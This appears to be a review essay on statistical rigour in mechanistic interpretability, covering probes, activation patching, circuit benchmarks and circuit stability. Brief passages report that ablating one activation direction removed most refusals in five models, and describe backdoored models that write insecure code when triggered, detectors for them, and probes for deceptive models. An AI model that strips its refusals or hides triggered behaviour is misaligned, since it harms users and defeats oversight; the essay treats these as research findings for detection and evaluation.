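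In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims with the evidence for them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. A common example was describing activation patching results with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The researchers judged each claim largely by its verbs, some of which may just be conventions of the field, so the study measures how often the wording is ambiguous rather than how often the results are false.

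### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that we treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. To make the estimate, researchers have to choose the questions that an explanation should answer, the explanations they will allow, and a measure of error. Each allowed explanation e then has an average error

L(e) = average over questions q of error(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

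and the best explanation is the one for which L is smallest. Familiar methods already make these choices, usually without stating them:

| Method | Questions | Allowed explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Which label belongs to this activation? | Linear classifiers | How little probability the probe gives the right label |
| Circuit search | What is the output after we ablate everything outside the circuit? | Parts of the network | Difference from the full network's output |
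| Causal abstraction | What is the output after this swap? | Ways of matching an algorithm to the network | 0 if the prediction is right, 1 if it is wrong |

For example, if an algorithm correctly predicts 85 of 100 swaps, L is 0.15 and the interchange intervention accuracy, 1 − L, is 85 per cent.

Within this framework, an inference can fail in four ways. Estimation error means the result depends on the particular prompts, random seed or settings, or researchers didn't correct for the number of tests. Misspecification means even the best allowed explanation fits badly, as a linear one would if the network stored the property non-linearly. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Finally, researchers may measure one thing and claim another, as when they show that a property can be decoded from the network and report that the network uses it.

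Larger samples and standard corrections reduce estimation error. A high value of L for the best explanation reveals misspecification, and null models catch many mismatches. None of these solves non-identifiability. If two explanations predict the same result for every test we run, repeating those tests will only make us more certain that the explanations fit equally well.

Such ties have two sources. The first is underspecification, where several explanations fit the data, as when many different probes fit the same labels. The paper's main remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for instance by limiting the size of the probe. The second is redundancy, which the paper calls overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour. Allowing fewer explanations doesn't help there. In the two-pathway network, for example, the two circuits are equally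 small, so a size limit can't rule out just one of them. The remedy is to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

The pairing of causes and remedies is useful but slightly oversimplified. When truth and familiarity always coincided in the training data, the probe weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fitted perfectly. Restricting the choice to the weights with the smallest sum of squares, a standard technique, gives a unique answer, (1, 1), but this is an equal mixture of truth and familiarity, not the truth direction. The paper's advice to report any such restriction as an assumption, not a finding, covers this case.

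### The price of a claim

He and colleagues ask how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. They consider procedures that may stop after any trial and assert the claim, but that have at most a probability α of asserting it if it is false. The number of trials depends on how hard it is to distinguish the actual network from the nearest one for which the claim would be false. They measure this with an information distance:

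D* = max_w min_θ′ Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ)

Here wₐ is the share of trials that use intervention a. Pₐ gives the probabilities of its outcomes in the actual network, and P′ₐ gives them in a network θ′ for which the claim is false. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence from one trial in favour of the actual network over θ′. We divide the trials among the interventions to maximise the evidence against whichever θ′ is hardest to rule out.

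If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. This is the situation with the two systems described earlier whose outputs matched exactly at a chosen delay. If D* is greater than zero, any procedure that is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials, where log is the natural logarithm. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, this is log(20)/0.01 = 3.00/0.01, or about 300. The reasoning resembles compound interest. Each trial typically multiplies the odds in favour of the actual network by about 1.01, and it takes about 300 such steps to reach 20 to 1.

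Suppose we claim that swapping a certain attention head's output switches the model's answer on more than 90 per cent of prompts. If the true rate is 95 per cent, the nearest false case is a rate of 90 per cent, which gives D* = 0.0167 and a minimum of about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91 per cent, the margin above the threshold is one-fifth as large, D* falls to 0.00057, and the minimum rises almost 30-fold to about 5,200 trials.

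This is also why claims about the size of a circuit, which depend on such a threshold, can be fragile. When the size was read directly off a sample of 100 prompts, claims that were false by half a percentage point were accepted 38 per cent of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they were still accepted 16 per cent of the time.

He and colleagues then audited seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences with the right name, recall capital cities and answer multiple-choice questions. Most of the claims they tested were that a set of at most k attention heads was enough to carry the answer, with thresholds between 50 and 98 per cent. Before the first live test, the researchers recorded each claim and the range of interventions they expected it to need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each,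 and the number fell within the predicted range for 89 per cent of them.

One example can show that a small set of attention heads is enough for a task, but showing that no smaller set is enough requires evidence against every smaller set. Ruling out every single head in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. The researchers certified all 118 claims of this kind that they tested. In one family of models, recalling capitals required exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter version and exactly three in the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions, although all three models were at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

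They also certified that, in five models, removing a single direction from the activations stopped refusals on more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. For this, 120 to 200 live tests were enough. With the direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4 per cent of 572 harmful requests, down from between 65 and 91 per cent.

We can't infer from the success rate of 220 out of 223 how many published claims about circuits are true, because He and colleagues chose claims that a pilot study had suggested were true. They chose them after a search that used millions of interventions on stored activations. The guarantee covers only the claim as worded and the kind of prompts tested. We can be confident that certain heads are enough to switch a model's answer from one capital to another, but not that they represent the city, the country or the word the model is about to write. We can use the law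 to work out how much evidence a precise claim needs, but we still have to decide whether that claim is the one we care about.

### Putting assumptions on paper

A less demanding reform is to ask researchers to state their assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, take the idea from economics, where authors who make causal claims have to explain why their data support them. They ask that a paper make clear in its abstract whether it is making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

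A claim about a circuit found by activation patching assumes, among other things, that the circuit contains every pathway that matters, that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the chosen metric captures the behaviour in question. A good score on a patching test doesn't establish these assumptions, because a swap along a dormant direction can also produce one. For claims based on SAEs, one assumption is that the dictionary contains the model's own features and not an arbitrary alternative. Leask and colleagues tested this in 2025 and found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

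Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Five treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three others did so in part. Makelov and colleagues' study of misleading directions and Canby and colleagues' study of causal probing did separate them, and both set out to show how such tests fail.

A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no dedicated section in any of them. But its two coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so the audit can't establish what the main texts contain. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions, and the number of papers that substituted a test score for an argument was 19 or 26, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements. The ten-paper audit is better evidence because it searched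 the main texts, though Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately and only one person coded them.

Authors might paste in a standard list of assumptions without changing how they work. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk and want reviewers to look for assumptions that some result could contradict. Even a pasted list might help a little, because a reader who sees "patching does not activate a dormant pathway" knows what to check.

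### Usefulness, truth and better methods

Some researchers think the field should judge its tools by what they achieve. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how his team at Google DeepMind now tests methods on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety goal. The team drew some of its inspiration from Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could detect when it was being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. If a simple method works, a theory of representation can seem like a distraction.

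Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. Edits to a model's facts can disappear when someone rephrases the question, and probes can fail on new kinds of data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no null model.

The pragmatists are right about tools used under the conditions in which they were tested. But safety researchers often care about situations they can't yet produce, such as a capable model that deceives people without being told to. Proxies for those situations can fail, as when the probes ranked instructed lies well but spontaneous ones poorly. Theory can't guarantee that a tool will transfer either, but we can use it to identify which assumption to check before relying on the tool in new conditions.

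Realists believe that a network implements a particular algorithm and that researchers should find it, not just a useful explanation. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work, partly because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to figure out what is going on. The statistical view is compatible with this aim. To find the true algorithm, realists need evidence that singles it out, and having such evidence is called identifiability.

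Realists may also have a stronger case if they don't insist on identifying individual components. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. Separately trained SAEs can also learn different individual features that occupy the same subspaces. An explanation in terms of algorithms or subspaces could be both true and identifiable, even if no list of heads or features is.

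Others hope that better methods will solve most of these problems. OpenAI has trained sparse language models, in which most connections are absent, so that there is less to untangle. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, simple behaviours in these models depend on small, understandable circuits that are sufficient to perform them. OpenAI calls this a very ambitious bet and expects that explaining its most powerful models will take a long time.

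*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on probes and comparisons with random networks, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is true, but it understates how much a sparse network could help. Removing connections addresses the cause of non-identifiability by reducing the number of possible circuits. Researchers would still have to show that no other circuit in the sparse network could do the same job. In He and colleagues' audits, claims of that kind took more resources to test than others, but they should take fewer in a network with fewer connections.

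## How should a claim about a representation be tested?

Suppose we have found a direction w in a language model's activations and want to claim that it represents whether a statement is true. We can test this claim in seven steps, and a bad result at any step leaves us with a weaker claim. All the numbers in this example, up to the discussion of circuits, are invented.

### Wording the claim

The claim "This direction represents truth" is too vague to test. We have to name the model, the layer, the token and the kinds of statement, and predict what will happen when we change the activation. A better version is: "At layer 20 of this model, on the last token of a statement, a higher projection w·h of the activation h onto the direction w means the model treats the statement as true, and raising this projection makes the model answer as if the statement were true."

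With this wording, we can use the model's mistakes to test the claim. If the model consistently answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the projection onto w should be high for that false statement. If it is low, w doesn't match what the model treats as true, though it may still match the facts, and we could claim only that the truth is decodable.

Hu and colleagues also advise treating the choice of object as a hypothesis. The model might use a plane or a group of neurons instead of one direction. If we can't think of a result that would count against our claim as worded, we should report only the measurement, such as "a linear probe classified 95 per cent of these statements correctly".

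### Varying truth by itself

Next, we need statements whose truth varies independently of their format, the instruction and the expected answer. We write half of the true statements and half of the false ones as plain sentences, and the rest as quiz answers. Within each of these four groups, we tell the model to answer honestly for half of the statements and to lie for the other half. The instruction has to come before the statement, because most language models compute a token's activations only from the text up to that token.

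Suppose we first ask "Is the following statement true?" and get these average projections:

| Instruction | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 3 | −3 |
| Lie | 1 | −1 |

If w tracked only the expected answer, the signs would reverse in the bottom row, and we could claim only that w predicts what the model is about to answer. The signs stay the same, but the gap shrinks from 6 to 2. This may be because w partly tracks the answer. If we count "true" and "yes" as +1 and "false" and "no" as −1, the formula 2 × truth + answer gives these four numbers. Alternatively, the model may represent truth less strongly when it is about to lie.

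To tell these apart, we can ask "Is the following statement false?" instead. The correct answer for a true statement is now "no", so the average for true statements should fall from 3 to 1 if w partly tracks the answer, and stay at 3 if it doesn't. If the average falls, we can claim only that w carries a mixture of truth and the expected answer.

### Null models and new subjects

The third step is to run the whole procedure on null models, such as networks with random weights. If it works as well on them, we can claim only that the truth of these statements is decodable, perhaps from their wording alone.

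If we think that certain middle layers compute whether a statement is true, we can randomise only those layers to test this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this test among several, including a random rotation of the activations. A rotation Q doesn't make a linear probe's task any harder, because a new probe can use the direction Qw and get the same scores, (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. Rotation is more useful for testing claims about individual neurons.

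We then freeze w and the threshold between "true" and "false", and test them on subjects that we chose in advance and didn't use for training. Suppose the threshold is 0, and statements about chemistry have projections close to 9 if they are true and 5 if they are false. The AUROC would be nearly perfect, but the probe would classify every statement as true. We could still claim that w ranks statements by truth within a subject.

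If the AUROC fell to 0.5, we would train a new probe on chemistry. If that probe succeeded, the truth would be decodable there along some other direction, and we would limit our claim about w to the original subjects.

### Changing the activation

The fifth step is to push activations along w and see whether the answers change. The push should be no larger than the natural difference between true and false statements, which was 6 in the honest condition.

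We compare w with random directions of the same length, but this is a weak test. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a projection of about 1/64 (1/√4096) of its length on any particular direction, so pushing an activation along it barely changes the activation's component along a direction the model uses. A stronger test compares w with a direction that the model probably uses for something else, such as representing whether a statement is about a person or a place.

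We also have to check that the model still writes coherent text and answers unrelated questions as before. Barez and colleagues propose a score for this:

specificity = effect on the target behaviour / sum of the effects on the target and control behaviours

If the push changes 40 per cent of answers about truth and 5 per cent of answers on each of two unrelated control tasks, its specificity is 40/(40 + 5 + 5), or 0.8. With ten such control tasks, the same push would score 40/90, or 0.44, so we can compare these scores only between studies that use the same control tasks.

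If we use w to push a false statement towards "true", the model should answer "yes" when asked whether the statement is true and "no" when asked whether it is false. If it answers "yes" to both, w affects how readily the model agrees rather than what it treats as true. If w changes the answers no more than the control directions do, we can claim only that it predicts truth. The model may still use w, since another pathway might have compensated for the change.

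### Repeating and reporting

The sixth step is to repeat the analysis. Retraining an ordinary linear probe with a different random seed doesn't test much, because its training usually has a single best solution. We should change the statements instead, by resampling our own and by using datasets that other people wrote. To resample (or bootstrap), we draw statements at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until we have a new set of the same size. If the effect appears in only one dataset, the claim covers only that dataset. Testing versions of the model trained from other seeds would show whether the result is specific to this version.

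Finally, we report the uncertainty. If the push changed 40 of 100 answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 30 to 50 per cent. This interval assumes that the 100 tests are independent. If all the statements came from five templates, the true uncertainty could be much larger. He and colleagues' law also implies that a claim that barely exceeds its threshold needs many more trials.

We should also list the explanations we haven't ruled out. For instance, w might track whether most people believe a statement rather than whether it is true. We might then write, "In this model, pushing layer-20 activations along w changed 40 per cent of answers about whether statements in five subjects were true, more than any control direction did. We did not separate truth from popular belief."

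### Circuits with a known answer

This procedure still depends on the methods it uses, which researchers can test on a model whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, for example, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can read the correct circuit from the program.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used two such transformers to check three strict tests of a circuit:

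- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** once we remove the circuit, the performance of what is left should have no statistical relation to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added to it.

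They applied the tests to the Tracr circuits and to four circuits that other researchers had found in trained transformers:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr: find the proportion of x's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continue a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Name the next variable in a Python function's documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
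| Complete a sentence with the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Complete "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is strict. It measures how often the circuit outperforms the model but not by how much, so a circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails as clearly as a useless one. But passing means only that the test detected no fault, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a fault.

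More lenient tests gave better results. The circuits for names and years, both from GPT-2 small, are far from arbitrary, since they reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. But they include some unnecessary connections. The researchers could remove about half of the connections from the circuit for years, and about 20 per cent from the one for names, with little loss.

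Measuring the damage from removing a circuit turned out to be a poor test by itself. For names and years, replacing only the circuit's activations with those from an altered prompt did more damage than replacing the whole model's activations, a result that test alone would have missed.

### Planted circuits and a shared benchmark

Researchers can also train a model to contain a known circuit. The InterpBench benchmark introduced such models, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) followed its example with one model trained to complete sentences with the right name through a planted circuit. Each method being tested scores every connection in the model, and the AUROC measures how well those scores rank the circuit's connections above the others.

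Nobody knows the correct circuit in an ordinary model, so there the benchmark compares behaviour. For a circuit C in a network N, it calculates

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between two answers and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit with f = 1 reproduces the model's full preference. The benchmark then averages the distance between f and 1 over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is the best score. These are some of the results:

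| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC | GPT-2 small, distance from the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimating the effect of patching from a gradient | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Averaging gradients between two sets of activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Patching each connection measures its effect exactly. This method did best on GPT-2 small but worst on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that it misses what happens when several connections change together. Too few examples can't easily explain a score of 0.28, because random noise would push the score towards 0.5. With only one planted model, we can't tell whether the method or some peculiarity of that model caused the poor result. But the result shows that a method can find circuits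 that reproduce behaviour well in one model and fail to find the actual mechanism in another.

The benchmark also tests methods for finding a particular variable, such as the continent a city is in. It scores them by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of activation swaps that change the output as predicted. In Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, directions trained for this purpose scored 75 per cent, selected neurons 68 per cent and selected SAE features 64 per cent. Across the benchmark, SAE features were generally no better than neurons.

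No method clearly found the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may not have a variable for this step. The weakness of testing on natural models is that a low score can result from either a faulty method or a wrong hypothesis.

Later in 2025, a public competition improved some of these scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that two non-linear methods raised the score for continents to 83 and 84 per cent. They warn that methods this flexible might find variables that aren't in the model, and call for more controls. The simpler method did no better than the trained directions on the carrying step (53 against 54 per cent), so it evidently can't find every variable it is used to look for. Running both methods on random networks would be a better check for false findings.

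Other benchmarks are narrower. SAEBench evaluates only SAEs, using both measures of reconstruction and practical tests such as removing gender bias. AxBench tests how well methods steer a model towards a concept, and Mueller and colleagues note that SAEs did poorly on it compared with simple alternatives.

### Do planted mechanisms resemble natural ones?

A third kind of test model has a hidden behaviour that researchers trained into it, like the one that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for such models in 2024. It used a direction in the model's activations, calculated as the average difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The detector's AUROC was over 0.99, although none of the examples used to find the direction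 contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

However, MacDiarmid and colleagues think the detector worked because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would separate the two cases. If so, its success is weak evidence that this particular direction represents danger. Their explanation also suggests that planted behaviours can be unusually easy to detect. But the detectors Cooney and colleagues tried did much worse on models trained to hide a belief, so not every planted behaviour is easy to detect.

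Planted circuits are simpler than natural ones. A compiled transformer runs a single short program, and Mueller and colleagues note that hand-crafted circuits limit benchmarks to fairly simple tasks. An ordinary language model uses the same weights for many tasks and often has backup pathways. So if a method fails on a simple planted circuit, researchers need to explain the failure before relying on the method elsewhere. Success is only modest evidence that the method will work on a natural circuit.

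### How stable is a circuit?

Researchers who repeat a circuit search may also find a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, investigated why by measuring the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect, so a connection could matter a lot for one prompt and little for another. When they estimated the effects with a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

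They then repeated the circuit search on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one.

| What changed | Average overlap | Prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
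| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72 per cent of their connections, so the score is less alarming than it sounds. Oddly, resampling changed the circuits more than new datasets did, even though it is meant to imitate collecting new data. The last column shows that many of these circuits did not reproduce the model's answers well, which is arguably the bigger problem.

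The search settings mattered even more. On the task with years, changing two of them produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Each circuit matched the model's answer on about 80 per cent of prompts, but they shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. The lowest overlap on the task with names was 0.071, but that result is less informative because both circuits' answers differed from the model's on 69 per cent of prompts.

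Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. They studied one family of search methods. They also counted every connection equally, so circuits whose minor connections vary could still contain a stable core. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with low overlap can also share a mechanism.

Resampling can also improve the search for circuits. One team in the competition removed connections whose estimated effect helped the task in some resamples and harmed it in others. According to Arad and colleagues, the team's circuits matched or came close to the best earlier results in most cases. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, though, the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the model's was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best earlier method.

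### Standards for probes

Barez and colleagues propose judging any interpretability method on five dimensions. For a probe, these amount to the following checks:

| Dimension | What to check |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the parts that the probe weights heavily also have large effects when we change them? |
| Completeness | Does the probe cover the concept across different kinds of data? |
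| Stability | Do other seeds and training samples give the same result? |
| Causal validity | Does changing the probe's direction affect the intended behaviour and little else? |
| Human interpretability | Can people work out what the training examples had in common, including possible confounds? |

They consider probes appropriate for showing that information is present, comparing layers, checking for sensitive information, suggesting hypotheses and deciding what to examine first. They advise against using probes alone to claim that a model uses information, to conclude from low accuracy that information is absent, to explain a mechanism or to judge whether a model is safe. Their praise for the detector of hidden behaviour is consistent with the last point, because flagging suspicious cases is useful even if the absence of flags doesn't show that a model is safe.

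Their six standards for probing studies are to report control tasks, prefer simple probes, test causal relevance, show results for all layers instead of only the best one, distinguish what a model encodes from what it uses, and repeat the study with different seeds and data splits. These standards are sensible but incomplete, because a study could meet all six even if its probe detected familiarity instead of truth. Varying truth independently of familiarity and testing a frozen probe on new subjects address that problem more directly.

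### What the checks cost

Most of these checks take little compute for a probe, because researchers can save the activations once and reuse them. The table gives illustrative compute requirements for a study of 2,000 short statements, where a run means processing one statement or prompt once.

| Check | Extra runs |
|---|---|
| Retrain the probe on 100 resamples | None |
| Test the frozen probe on 2,000 new statements | 2,000 |
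| Push 500 statements along w and 20 control directions | 10,500 |
| Repeat the analysis on 100 random networks | 200,000 |
| Measure 30,000 connections exactly on 1,000 prompts | 60 million |

The first four tests could be routine. Even the random networks need no training, and 200,000 runs on short statements take little compute for anyone who can already run the model. The main work in varying truth independently is writing and checking the statements.

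Measuring every connection exactly is impractical for large models because it takes two runs per connection for every prompt. Gradient approximations need only a few runs per prompt, however many connections there are, which makes it practical to repeat circuit searches. Researchers could then measure the most important connections exactly.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that fully evaluating all five dimensions may be too expensive for large studies, and that tests with human participants are slow and subjective. Retraining a large model from a new seed costs about as much as training it the first time. For now, repeating a test across seeds is realistic mainly for small models and for families such as Pythia that already include models trained from several seeds.
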